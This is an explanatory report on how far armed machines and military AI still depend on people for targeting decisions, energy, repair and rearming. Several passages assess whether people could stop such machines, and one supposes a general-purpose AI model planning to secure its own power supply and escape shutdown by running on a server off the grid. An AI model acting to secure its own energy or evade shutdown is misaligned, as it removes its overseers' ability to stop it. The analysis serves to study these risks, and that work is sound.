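Outsiders will probably struggle to count accurately how often software selects the target. Experts can identify a missile from its debris, but whether a person or the software selected the target may depend on a setting that wreckage rarely preserves. Zaporizhzhia was an exception because some drones failed to explode and Russia had left their computers unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it, which also makes Ukrainian drones harder for anyone else to examine.

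### Uncrewed machines with people at the controls

Many weapons are less autonomous than they look. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns and others cleared mines. But CSIS notes that people steered all of them remotely, so soldiers still made the decisions.

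Ground robots are particularly far behind, partly because they have to cope with mud, ditches and rubble. Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, found that remote gun turrets jammed, lost their alignment and were poorly calibrated, so they needed highly skilled operators. The units it studied wanted turrets that were simpler to fire and robots that were easy to maintain, with only a little autonomy for jobs such as carrying supplies or fetching the wounded.

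In a swarm, drones share information and adjust to one another. Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike, without direct human intervention. People had still sent them there, so the software seems to have decided little more than the timing of the strike. Three drones are also a very small swarm. According to CSIS, swarming in 2024 was limited to small experiments, and nobody had yet developed drones that could plan and adapt together.

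Ukraine has damaged and sunk Russian warships with explosive boats that operators steer over satellite links. Remote pilots control armed drones such as the American Reaper. Newer aircraft will fly themselves for more of the mission. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* describes the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft, still in development, as semi-autonomous drones that will accompany crewed fighters. Flying in formation without a pilot takes very capable software, but it doesn't involve deciding to use force.

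### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead it, though its name could suggest a headquarters run by machines, and its purpose is to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The command does not exist yet, although some headlines implied that it did. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress and is aiming for 1 October 2027.

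Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the control over people, money and purchasing that the army or navy has. Until the command exists, an effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers and companies together to develop equipment quickly. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo, released after the speech, that puts the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems in charge of the project. Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

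These plans cover buying drones, training their crews and organising units. None of the reported measures directly changes who approves an attack, but they could do so indirectly. If the number of drones grows much faster than the number of operators, each operator will have less time per target.

### Software that proposes targets

Software can shape an attack long before anyone launches a weapon. AI can sort the huge numbers of images, intercepted messages and reports that intelligence staff have to go through, and it can suggest and rank targets. Language models can also summarise documents and draft plans. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in the kind of text and sound analysis done by Griselda, a Ukrainian tool that extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. The US military is also interested in general-purpose models, and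 in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A language model in a headquarters produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. The model is therefore much less autonomous than a drone that selects its own target, but its advice can influence far more attacks. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the growing use of AI to generate targets was evident in the war against Iran, in which US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. He did not say how many of those targets software had proposed.

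Human approval is a weaker safeguard when officers have less time to review each target. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, which requires 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, two or three officers can do it, but they will hardly have time to look at anything except the software's own summary. If 5 percent of the proposed targets were wrong and the officers caught half of those, they would still approve 25 wrongful strikes a day.

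Officers also cannot review sites the software does not show them. If it reduces 10,000 possible sites to 200, officers may judge those 200 carefully and still miss a better target, or a reason to doubt one on the list, among the other 9,800. They can correct some of this by inspecting a sample of the rejected sites.

These systems attract less diplomatic attention than killer drones, which is why Rickli called the UN talks' agenda "very narrow". Israel, for example, has used AI to identify targets in Gaza, according to KSL. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI in Gaza and Iran to serious harm to civilians. These reports do not show that software caused the harm, since people also approve bad strikes without AI.

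### Who may launch nuclear weapons

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had joined neither statement by the end of that year.

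The promise of 2022 extends to the information behind the decision, so it should cover the warning systems that detect an attack. The American and Chinese presidents mentioned only the decision itself. Under their wording, software could detect an apparent attack, do Stanislav Petrov's 1983 job of judging whether it is real, and recommend a response, as long as a person then gave the order.

The Soviet Union came closer to automatic launch than these promises would allow. In the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. According to later accounts by people who had worked on it, the leadership could activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a few officers in a bunker, who would decide alone whether to launch. Soviet planners had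 considered leaving those officers out but decided against it.

A government could be tempted to automate more of this, because modern AI could give faster and better warning when a leader may have only minutes to respond. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that security experts in the United States and China have called for agreed limits on military AI, including in nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a state keeps to such limits, but states have a good reason to keep to the nuclear limits, since an accidental nuclear war would also destroy the country that started it.

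### What has passed to software

People still decide whether to go to war, which missions to carry out, when to launch weapons and in which areas to use them, though software increasingly advises them. Software controls the strike itself in ship defences and in drones with terminal guidance. It has selected targets among incoming missiles for decades, and has selected targets on the ground in tests and in an unknown number of attacks. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry's AI agency expects autonomy to become a battlefield reality "very quickly", but the ground robots of 2026 suggest that progress will be uneven.

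Breaking off an attack is different because often nobody can do it, either in the last seconds, when a weapon uses terminal guidance, or during the whole flight, when a drone has no antenna. The premise that commands can fail is therefore already true of ordinary weapons, by design and without any misalignment. At present, the period when nobody can recall the weapon usually lasts only seconds or minutes, because it soon hits something or runs out of power.

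## How long can armed machines run before people must refuel them?

Most armed machines today run out of fuel or battery charge within about a day, and the small attack drones used in the war in Ukraine last only minutes. A few uncrewed aircraft and vessels have run for weeks or months without refuelling, but they carried sensors or radio equipment and no weapons.

### Records and design goals

AALTO, an Airbus subsidiary, holds the record for the longest continuous flight with Zephyr, a solar aircraft that flies in the stratosphere. The aircraft stayed up for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, three days longer than Zephyr's previous best in 2022, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025). FlightGlobal reports that it flew from Kenya to Australia. Skydweller, a much larger solar aircraft, flew for 73 hours in a US Navy test, according to Naval Aviation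 News' *Navy Demonstrates Multi-Day Solar UAS Flight* (2025).

Defiant, a 55-metre experimental ship from DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme, has no accommodation for a crew. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* gives its design goal as up to a year at sea without human intervention, but Arc, the company that will supply the ship's electrical system, gives only 90 days in Seapower's *Arc to Power DARPA's No Manning Required Ship Program* (2026). Defiant's reported voyages have been far shorter. In September 2025 it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, and later that month it sailed another 1,000. Engineers then spent the winter making it more reliable.

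A ship that can go a year without human intervention may still need to refuel during that year. Naval Technology gives Defiant's range as 7,000 nautical miles. On its first ocean voyage, the ship covered about 220 nautical miles a day, and at that rate it would run out of fuel in about 32 days. To make its fuel last 90 days, it would have to average about 3 knots, and for a year, less than 1 knot. These figures are rough because a ship burns less fuel per mile at low speed, but its electronics use power even when it drifts.

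A small boat can stay at sea for a long time by moving slowly. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a T38 Devil Ray, a fast uncrewed boat, spent 192 hours at sea without an escort. It went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position and came back by itself. Its average speed over the eight days was therefore roughly 4 knots.

Manta Ray, a large DARPA underwater drone, has no public endurance figure. Nextgov's *Giant military manta ray drone passes first ocean test* (2024) says only that it is meant to roam the oceans for "very long periods of time" without refuelling.

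| Class | Example | Time without refuelling | Armed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small battery drones | Small quadcopter | About 10 minutes | Often | Turchin's estimate |
| Loitering munitions | Switchblade 600 | About 40 minutes | Yes | Maker's specification |
| Large fuelled drones | MQ-9A Reaper | Up to 27 hours | Yes | Maker's specification |
| Ground robots | THeMIS, with diesel generator | Up to 15 hours | Some versions | Maker's specification |
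| Uncrewed boats | T38 Devil Ray | 8 days | In some exercises | Shephard Media |
| Uncrewed ships | Defiant | 5 days on its first ocean voyage; goal of 90 days to a year | No | DARPA; Seapower |
| Undersea vehicles | Manta Ray | No public figure | No | Nextgov |
| Solar aircraft | Skydweller | 3 days | No | Naval Aviation News |
| Solar aircraft | Zephyr | 67 days | No | AALTO |

Makers' specifications assume good conditions, and a loaded robot in deep mud will stop much sooner.

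Endurance matters less for a weapon that destroys itself, because it needs to reach its target only once. It can also wait on the ground. Both sides in Ukraine have landed explosive drones beside roads to ambush passing vehicles. If such a drone had a 150 watt-hour battery and kept half the charge for its attack, the other half would power about seven minutes of flight at 600 watts. On the ground, the same charge would last 25 hours with the camera and radio drawing 3 watts, or about two months with only a 0.05-watt sensor on.

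### A solar robot's day

Solar panels are the simplest way for a machine to get its own energy. An illustrative ground robot has a 200-watt panel, which measures about one square metre. Night, clouds and low sun reduce its average output to 17 percent of the maximum, so in a day it collects

$$200 \text{ W} \times 0.17 \times 24 \text{ h} \approx 816 \text{ watt-hours}$$

or about 0.8 kilowatt-hours. If the robot uses 400 watts when it moves, it can move for

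$$\frac{816 \text{ Wh}}{400 \text{ W}} \approx 2 \text{ hours}$$

and must rest for the other 22. At walking pace it covers about 10 kilometres a day, the same distance that Turchin guessed for small solar drones. In a dark winter the average might fall to 5 percent, which leaves about 36 minutes of movement.

The panel's average output is 34 watts per square metre. PowerLight Technologies, a company that sells an alternative to solar power, gives a range of 20 to 150 depending on the place and season, so the robot's panel is near the low end. Better sunshine could give it several more hours a day. But these figures leave out battery losses and the power the robot's electronics use while it rests.

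Such a robot has energy autonomy at the machine level, and anyone could build one from parts in a catalogue. It would be poorly suited to attacking, since an enemy could walk away during the 22 hours when it must stay still, and better suited to guarding a place where it didn't need to move.

### Weight in the air, choice at sea

A solar aircraft has to collect enough energy by day to get through the night. Zephyr can do this because it weighs very little. The version that flew in 2018 weighed 165 pounds (75 kilograms) and had a wingspan of 82 feet (25 metres), according to CleanTechnica's *Airbus Zephyr Solar Powered Plane Sets New Record* (2018). It flew at about 70,000 feet, above the weather, so clouds did not block its sunlight. A Hellfire missile, a common weapon on the Reaper, weighs nearly two-thirds as much as Zephyr.

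Solar panels couldn't keep the Reaper flying either. If it needs about 200 kilowatts to cruise, it would need almost 6,000 square metres of the robot's panels, which is most of a football pitch. Its wings could hold a few dozen square metres at most. Better panels and batteries would narrow this gap, but not by a factor of a hundred.

Skydweller is big enough to carry more, and the Navy says its flight showed that it is feasible for the aircraft to collect at least as much energy as it uses. The Navy wants it to watch large areas of sea, so that other aircraft can do the jobs that need speed. Its low speed and huge wings would also make it easy to shoot down if it carried weapons near an enemy.

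Weight is much less of a problem for ships. Defiant can carry 60 tonnes, far more than a few missiles and their launcher weigh, so it is unarmed by choice and a navy could arm it. In a 2023 exercise in the Gulf, the US Navy fired small munitions at a target boat from a T38. An armed vessel that can stay out for weeks is therefore much closer than an armed aircraft that can do the same, though the vessel would still burn diesel.

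### Docks and tankers

A docking station for drones is a weatherproof box with a landing pad. The drone navigates to it by satellite and then uses a camera to line itself up with a printed pattern. Once it has landed, either metal contacts charge its battery or a mechanical arm swaps it for a full one. Police forces and companies that inspect industrial sites already use these docks.

In an invented but realistic example, a drone flies for 30 minutes and charges for an hour. It is in the air a third of the time, so three drones can keep one up continuously. If a robotic arm swaps the battery in 3 minutes instead, a single drone can fly 91 percent of the time, but the dock needs three batteries to always have a charged one ready.

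Most docks take their electricity from the grid or a generator, so people still supply it. But a small surveillance drone needs little enough energy to run on solar power. If each flight uses 100 watt-hours, the solar robot's panel could power eight flights a day, or four hours in the air. Six panels could keep one drone up around the clock on an average day. A small drone fleet with solar docks could therefore supply its own energy with ordinary equipment. If the fleet were armed, its supply of grenades would probably limit it long before energy did.

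Ships need much more energy, and Defiant's designers plan to refuel it from a tanker. In a September 2025 test, a supply ship passed a line to Defiant, connected a fuel probe and pumped water in place of fuel. Nobody was aboard Defiant, but there were people on the supply ship. Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* lists autonomous refuelling among the programme's main features, which is accurate only for the ship receiving the fuel. If the tanker's crew refused to sail, Defiant would stop when it ran out of fuel.

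### Waves, wind and warm water

Some unarmed sea vehicles have run for a year on energy they collected themselves. The Wave Glider is a surface float with hinged fins hanging several metres below it on a cable. Waves lift the float, which pulls the fins up through calmer water, and the fins tilt to push the vehicle forward. Solar panels run the electronics. One Wave Glider crossed the Pacific from San Francisco to Australia in just over a year, arriving in November 2012. It moved at about walking pace, which is fast enough for measuring the ocean but too slow to chase a ship.

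Wind gives more speed. The American company Saildrone makes uncrewed boats that use a rigid sail, solar panels and, on the larger models, a diesel engine. In October 2025, Saildrone and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced plans to put missile launchers on these boats. Such a boat may become the first armed machine to get much of its energy from its surroundings. It could sail to its patrol area with little or no fuel and wait there for months, but people would still need to replace its missiles.

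Underwater there is no wind and very little light to draw power from, so the Manta Ray drone saves energy instead, partly by gliding. It makes itself slightly heavier than the water, and its wings turn the slow sinking into forward movement. It then makes itself lighter and glides upwards. The Atlas News' *DARPA Releases Photos of Manta Ray Autonomous UUV* (2024) reports that the drone can also anchor to the seabed and hibernate on very little power.

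DARPA's *Manta Ray* lists energy harvesting at useful depths as an aim of the programme. One known method uses the temperature difference between surface and deep water. Wax melts and expands in warm water, then solidifies and shrinks in cold water, and the pressure changes drive a small generator. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested such a float off Hawaii in 2009 and 2010 and got about 1.7 watt-hours from each dive. That was enough to run the float's instruments, but it would move the solar robot for only 15 seconds.

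DARPA's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024) describes full-scale trials off California in February and March 2024 that demonstrated the underwater vehicle's buoyancy, propellers and steering. The trials were too short to show that it can run for more than two months, and their results do not show that it can gather energy during a mission.

### Power by laser

Another way to keep a drone flying is to send it energy from the ground. A transmitter follows the drone with an infrared laser, and cells on board turn the light into electricity. They work much like solar cells but are suited to a single colour of very bright light. Live Science's *Drones could achieve 'infinite flight' after engineers create laser-based wireless power system* reports that one such receiver, from PowerLight, weighs 2.7 kilograms.

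DARPA (2025) set the distance record for sending power by laser with its Persistent Optical Wireless Energy Relay (POWER) programme. Its receiver on the ground in New Mexico collected more than 800 watts from a laser 8.6 kilometres away. The transmission lasted 30 seconds, so it delivered about 7 watt-hours, roughly half a phone charge.

PowerLight has since done this with a drone in flight. Its laser tracked a K1000ULE, a long-endurance electric drone, at altitudes of up to 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres), according to GeekWire, and delivered nearly a kilowatt, according to NextGen Defense. The Pentagon put more money into developing the system in October 2026, according to *US DOW invests in wireless laser self-charging tech* (Cawley, 2026).

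"Self-charging" is a misleading description, because the energy comes from a transmitter on the ground that someone has to supply with power. If a tenth of the transmitter's electricity reaches the drone, supplying it with one kilowatt takes a 10-kilowatt generator. Thick cloud blocks the beam, and the drone has to stay within range of the transmitter. PowerLight's advertised figure of up to 500 times as much power per area as sunlight compares its strongest beam (10,000 watts per square metre) with the weakest average sunshine (20 watts). Its weakest beam is only about 7 times as strong as the best sunshine.

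Laser charging could keep a drone flying for weeks, but only while the transmitter on the ground keeps working. People trying to stop the drone could switch off or destroy the transmitter, and the drone would then have only the charge left in its battery.

### Reactors on army bases

A nuclear reactor can supply a whole base for years on one load of fuel. Under its Janus programme, the US Army has chosen five companies to build small reactors, starting at five bases. It expects more than 20 reactors in all, with up to 2.2 billion dollars of government money, and aims to have the first running by September 2028 (US Army, *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors*, 2026). Their output ranges from 100 kilowatts to about 20 megawatts (Power Magazine, *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program*). One of the designs can run for eight years or more before refuelling.

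A small reactor producing one megawatt would supply 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for 30,000 of the illustrative battery-powered robots to move for two hours each. It could not directly power Reapers, which burn liquid fuel.

Janus is meant to protect bases from power cuts. The bases will stay connected to the grid, and the reactors will supply only part of their electricity. If the grid fails, critical equipment will get the reactors' power first. The companies will own the reactors, and their staff will run and maintain them. People could therefore still cut the power by telling those staff to shut a reactor down, unless the armed machines it charged were guarding it.

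The five bases are fixed sites, but the army is also considering mobile forces. The American Nuclear Society's *Army's Janus Program to boost advanced nuclear reactors* traces Janus to Project Pele, which set out to build a microreactor that the military could transport. Such a reactor could free a distant outpost from most of its fuel convoys. It would also remove one of the easiest ways to stop the outpost's machines, which is to cut off fuel deliveries.

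### Fuel from vegetation

EATR, a 2009 robot, was meant to fuel itself by burning plants it found around it. Its builders had made only one component when the publicity started. Popular Science's *Cyclone Biomass Engine Takes Next Step in Powering DARPA's EATR Bot* (2009) reported that by July, Cyclone Power Technologies had connected a furnace for plant matter to a steam generator. The steam was meant to drive a six-cylinder, 16-horsepower engine (about 12 kilowatts).

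The companies issued a press release calling the robot "strictly vegetarian" to end rumours that it would eat flesh (The Auto Channel, *Cyclone Power Technologies Responds to Rumors about "Flesh Eating" Military Robot*, 2009). Scientific American wrote at the time that the hard part was still to come.

The robot's builders hoped it would drive about 160 kilometres on 68 kilograms of vegetation. To drive that far each day, it would need 136 successful grabs of half a kilogram. At one grab a minute, gathering this fuel would take over two hours a day, not counting the trips between bushes. That might be tolerable in a dry forest, but it would be unworkable in a desert or under snow, and wet leaves burn badly.

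No army fielded EATR, but a similar design could still matter because the engine was also meant to run on petrol, kerosene or cooking oil. An armed robot that could burn almost anything would find plenty of fuel in an abandoned town, far more quickly than in a forest.

### Power for the AI

The software also uses energy, and how much depends on where it runs. An onboard computer such as the Nvidia Jetson Orin in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia draws 7 to 60 watts, depending on the model. For a drone that uses 500 watts to fly, an extra 25 watts shortens a 20-minute flight by only about one minute.

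Running the 25-watt computer all day would use 600 of the solar robot's 816 watt-hours, leaving enough for only half an hour of movement. Designers would have to keep the computer asleep most of the time and wake it when a simpler sensor detected something. An enemy could then drain the battery by setting off the sensor repeatedly.

Large language models usually run in data centres. A server with eight of the processors they use draws around 10 kilowatts, the average output of 300 of the robot's panels. A data centre has thousands of these processors. It takes its power from the grid or a plant on site, and its diesel generators can typically cover a power cut of a day or two. People operate all of this, and whether machines could replace them is a question about the whole industry. The weapons also need a radio link to the data centre, which an enemy can jam.

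Energy use matters for misalignment because a general-purpose model that could plan to secure its own power supply uses far more energy than the simple software on a cheap drone. At present, such a model also usually depends on data centers that people can switch off.

But a data centre isn't strictly necessary. One copy of a capable model can run on a single server, which a lorry can carry along with a generator. A ship could easily power one too. Naval Technology reports that Defiant is due to test generators with a total output of 800 kilowatts, so a 10-kilowatt server would add little to the load. Smaller models also keep improving, which will let designers get more planning from the same few watts.

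### Which armed machines find their own energy?

No weapon known to be in service collects the energy it needs to keep moving and fighting. Mines avoid this need by staying still, and roadside ambush drones reduce it by waiting in a low-power mode. Saildrone's armed boats would come closest to collecting the energy they need if they enter service, although the larger models also carry diesel.

Two Russian weapons carry their own nuclear reactors. In October 2025 Russia said that its Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and that Poseidon, a giant uncrewed torpedo, had run on nuclear power in a test. Both are designed to carry nuclear warheads. They are not strictly energy-autonomous, because people load the reactor fuel before launch. But waiting for the fuel to run out would be useless against Poseidon, which could stay at sea for months, and its warhead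 would make any wait dangerous.

People can still stop nearly all other armed machines by withholding energy. This works fastest on a machine that is already out on its own, while a force with a stock of fuel can keep going for much longer. A Reaper burns about 1.6 tonnes of fuel per day in the air, so a depot with 500 tonnes could keep ten of them flying continuously for about a month if someone was there to refuel them.

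## Can military machines repair, rearm and replace themselves?

No weapon known to be in service can replace its own broken parts, and people load the ammunition for almost all weapons. Software and robots now do some other work, such as landing aircraft and carrying supplies, and designers have found ways to delay repairs for months. So far, these changes have reduced the number of people a force needs, but it still needs some.

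### The people behind an uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board, but it still needs people on the ground. Before a Reaper takes off, mechanics inspect it, replace worn parts, refuel it and install software updates, and a weapons crew hangs missiles under its wings. They clean and check it again after it lands, and if it comes down somewhere else, someone has to fetch it. The U.S. Air Force says that people from more than 30 career fields operate or maintain its Reapers and older Predators.

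*Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives an old figure of about 170 people to keep one Predator or Reaper patrol going. A patrol by the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, took about 260 people, but about 160 of them analysed its images. At 170 people each, the 60 patrols the Air Force once flew around the clock would have needed about 10,200 people.

AI could take over many of these jobs without robot mechanics. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) describes an army company of 128 people that flies 10 to 12 Gray Eagles, close relatives of the Predator. Only 31 of them belong to the maintenance platoon. If software did everyone else's work, the company would still need about three people per aircraft. The Air Force may need more, since The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 55 people in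 one maintenance group for a single 24-hour patrol. Comparable figures for uncrewed ships and ground robots are hard to find.

The Air Force has begun to remove pilots from forward bases. Reapers can now take off and land by themselves, so they no longer need a local launch crew. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that maintainers still prepare the aircraft and set up their satellite connections. The Air Force has good reason to start with the pilots, because Norton counts 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators for each Reaper patrol, and the US Government Accountability Office found in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* that it had not met its staffing goals for either job.

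### How often do they fail?

The US military has lost uncrewed surveillance aircraft at a considerably higher rate than crewed ones, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The rate for the Global Hawk was 23 aircraft destroyed per million flying hours between 1994 and 2019, according to a CBO figure quoted in Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). That is one for every 43,500 hours, or about five years of continuous flight. The Navy had lost no P-8s, the crewed aircraft used for comparison.

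These figures leave out every fault that mechanics fixed in time. C4ISRNET's *Unmanned aircraft could provide low-cost boost for Air Force’s future aircraft inventory* gives older figures, with nearly 90 percent of Reapers and Predators fit for a mission. That is close to the 91 percent in the invented fleet that had a repair workshop. As in that fleet, people or machines were constantly repairing the Reapers, so the figure is weak evidence of how long they would last alone.

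A crash in August 2025 shows how little software can do about a broken part. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a Reaper drone was returning to base after a 19-hour mission when its engine lost power. The aircraft automatically tried to restart the engine five seconds later and again after nearly six minutes. Its crew in South Dakota then tried twice manually. All four attempts failed because a wire had chafed inside the unit that controls the fuel flow, and the crew had to bring the aircraft down on open ground. The loss was $23.6 million.

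The Reaper needed a new fuel control unit, which nobody could install during flight. The failure happened on the aircraft's first flight after an engine change, so recent human maintenance had not prevented it.

### Predicting a failure is not fixing it

Some parts give more warning before they fail. In predictive maintenance, sensors record signs of wear such as vibration and heat, and software compares them with readings from parts that later failed. It can then estimate how long a part will last. The software only identifies parts for a mechanic to replace, although news reports sometimes describe this as a machine looking after itself.

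Even predictive maintenance has been slow to spread. GAO's *Military Readiness* found that the Pentagon issued an interim policy on it in 2002, but the armed services made limited progress until recently. In Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022), GAO says the services were running pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on the forecasts. GAO attributed this partly to weak oversight and little support from maintainers.

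Maintainers may have good reason to be wary, because most warnings can be wrong even if the software is accurate. Suppose it checks 1,000 parts, 10 of which are about to fail. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20. Only 9 of its 29 warnings are correct. A mechanic can examine a part before throwing it away, but a machine that replaced every flagged part would use about three times as many spares as it needed.

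### Putting repairs off

DARPA's crewless ship Defiant carries more equipment than it needs so that it can do without mechanics for a while. DARPA calls this approach "graceful degradation", meaning that individual items may fail during a voyage as long as enough others keep working. The goal is a ship that can still reach 15 knots after a year at sea.

An invented ship shows what redundancy can achieve. It has four generators and needs any two of them. If each has a probability *p* of still working, independently of the others, the chance that at least two work is

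$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3$$

With *p* at 70 percent after one year, the result is about 92 percent. A ship with only two generators would need both to keep working, and the chance of that would be 49 percent.

Without repairs, the advantage fades. If the generators keep failing at the same rate, the four-generator ship has a 67 percent chance of enough power after two years and 13 percent after five. These figures are optimistic, because one batch of dirty fuel or one software fault could stop all four generators at once.

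Defiant's designers grouped its main equipment into modules so that workers could repair it with the tools of an ordinary yacht yard, and DARPA (2025) says nearly any port could maintain the ship. Defiant has entered harbour and docked by itself in DARPA's trials. It could therefore bring itself in for repairs, but the yard's workers would still have to do them.

Machines also wear out more slowly if they stay in a hangar. The US Air Force plans to keep its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones that will accompany fighters, in hangars most of the time, since software doesn't need regular flights to stay in practice as pilots do. General Wilsbach told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drones would probably fly about once a month. The unit that keeps them ready will have "an order of magnitude" fewer people than an ordinary drone squadron, according to the magazine's *New CCA Unit at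 Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’*.

In wartime much of this saving would disappear, because aircraft in daily use need mechanics every day. But a store of rarely used drones could remain dangerous for a long time with little maintenance. After years with none, some might not work, because seals and batteries age even in a hangar.

### A robot that went back for service every two days

Machines can already do some routine servicing. Small drones recharge or have their batteries swapped at automatic docks, and in 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid factory robot changing its own battery. Ground robots also carry 70 percent of one Ukrainian brigade's frontline supplies, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. One Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours, about 12 percent of the time. People still load these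 robots and steer most of them.

An armed robot that held a Ukrainian position in the summer of 2025 gives a better idea of what a fighting machine needs. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the robot, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, guarded an important intersection for 45 days. Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away. Headlines gave the impression that it had stayed there alone the whole time.

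In *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians*, a commander named Zinkevych says that the robot went every two days to a crew sheltering about 4 kilometres from the front. The crew serviced the gun, restocked the ammunition and recharged the battery, which took about four hours. Spare battery packs, which the unit bought with its own money, cut this to two hours.

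If the robot spent 48 hours at its post between stops, it was there 92 percent of the time with four-hour stops and 96 percent with two-hour stops. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* gives a different schedule, in which the robot withdrew to cover every evening. On either account it was very useful to soldiers who would otherwise have stood at the crossroads, but it could operate without support for a couple of days at most.

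### Rearming

The Droid's gun holds 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. A Browning of this type fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so the robot can shoot for about 36 seconds. If it fires 150 rounds a day in short bursts, it runs out of ammunition after two days, even if its battery is still charged. It could still watch the road and report targets to other weapons.

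"Automatic loading" usually means that a machine feeds a gun from its ammunition store, not that it refills the store. The Russian T-72 tank automatically loads its gun from a rotating tray of 22 shells, which soldiers refill by hand. A Phalanx gun on a warship can empty its magazine of about 1,550 rounds in some 20 seconds, and sailors then have to reload it.

Loading ammunition is harder to automate than charging a battery. A drone can land slightly crooked and still charge, but a crooked ammunition belt jams the gun, and someone has to clear it. Explosives also have to be safe in storage and armed in flight, so the crews of small attack drones often fit the detonator just before launch. A robot arm in a well-designed depot could probably do this, since factories already use machines to fill and assemble munitions. Armies have had little reason to build one because they already have soldiers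 at the launch site.

American warships normally reload large missiles into their vertical launchers in port, with a crane. In October 2024 sailors on the USS *Chosin* used a new device to load an empty missile canister at sea. An armed version of Defiant would have nobody on board to do this, so it would have to reload with a crewed ship alongside or return to port.

An army can avoid reloading by using each machine only once. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries parked nearby. Nobody had to rearm a drone during the attack, but people had prepared every one beforehand, and a second attack of the same size would have required another 117.

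Laser weapons need no ammunition at all. Suppose a 50-kilowatt laser has to shine on a small drone for five seconds to bring it down, and turns a third of its electricity into light. Each shot then uses

$$\frac{50 \text{ kW} \times 5 \text{ s}}{1/3} = 750 \text{ kJ} \approx 0.2 \text{ kWh}$$

The solar robot described earlier collects about 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for four laser shots if it did nothing else. It could not carry such a laser, but a ship or a fixed base could, and if the ship or base generated its own energy, the laser would not need ammunition deliveries. Fog and dust weaken the beam, and the optics need cleaning and repair. Most lasers of this size are meant for shooting down drones, so they are more useful for defending a machine force than for attacking a city.

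### Robots that take parts from other robots

Columbia University researchers have built robots that can replace part of their own bodies. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes machines made of identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at both ends attach it to other bars at almost any angle. The researchers call a robot's growth "metabolism" if the robot takes in only energy and more parts from outside, and any help comes from robots of the same kind.

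A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined and folded into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces). The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope.

A bar is programmed to shrink and let go when its battery runs low. In the repair test, the team triggered this in the bar that served as the robot's walking stick. That bar dropped off and rolled away. The robot then toppled itself over twice, lifted a new bar that it had already attached to, swung it into place and moved on. The replacement took about six minutes.

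Swapping parts in this way could greatly help a large group of robots. In a hypothetical group of 100, each robot needs seven working bars. If 10 percent of the bars fail at random, only about 48 robots still have all seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If the robots can exchange bars, the 630 that still work are enough for 90 robots. When half the bars have failed, the group has 50 working robots with exchanges and about one without. The group still shrinks, because exchanging old bars does not produce new ones.

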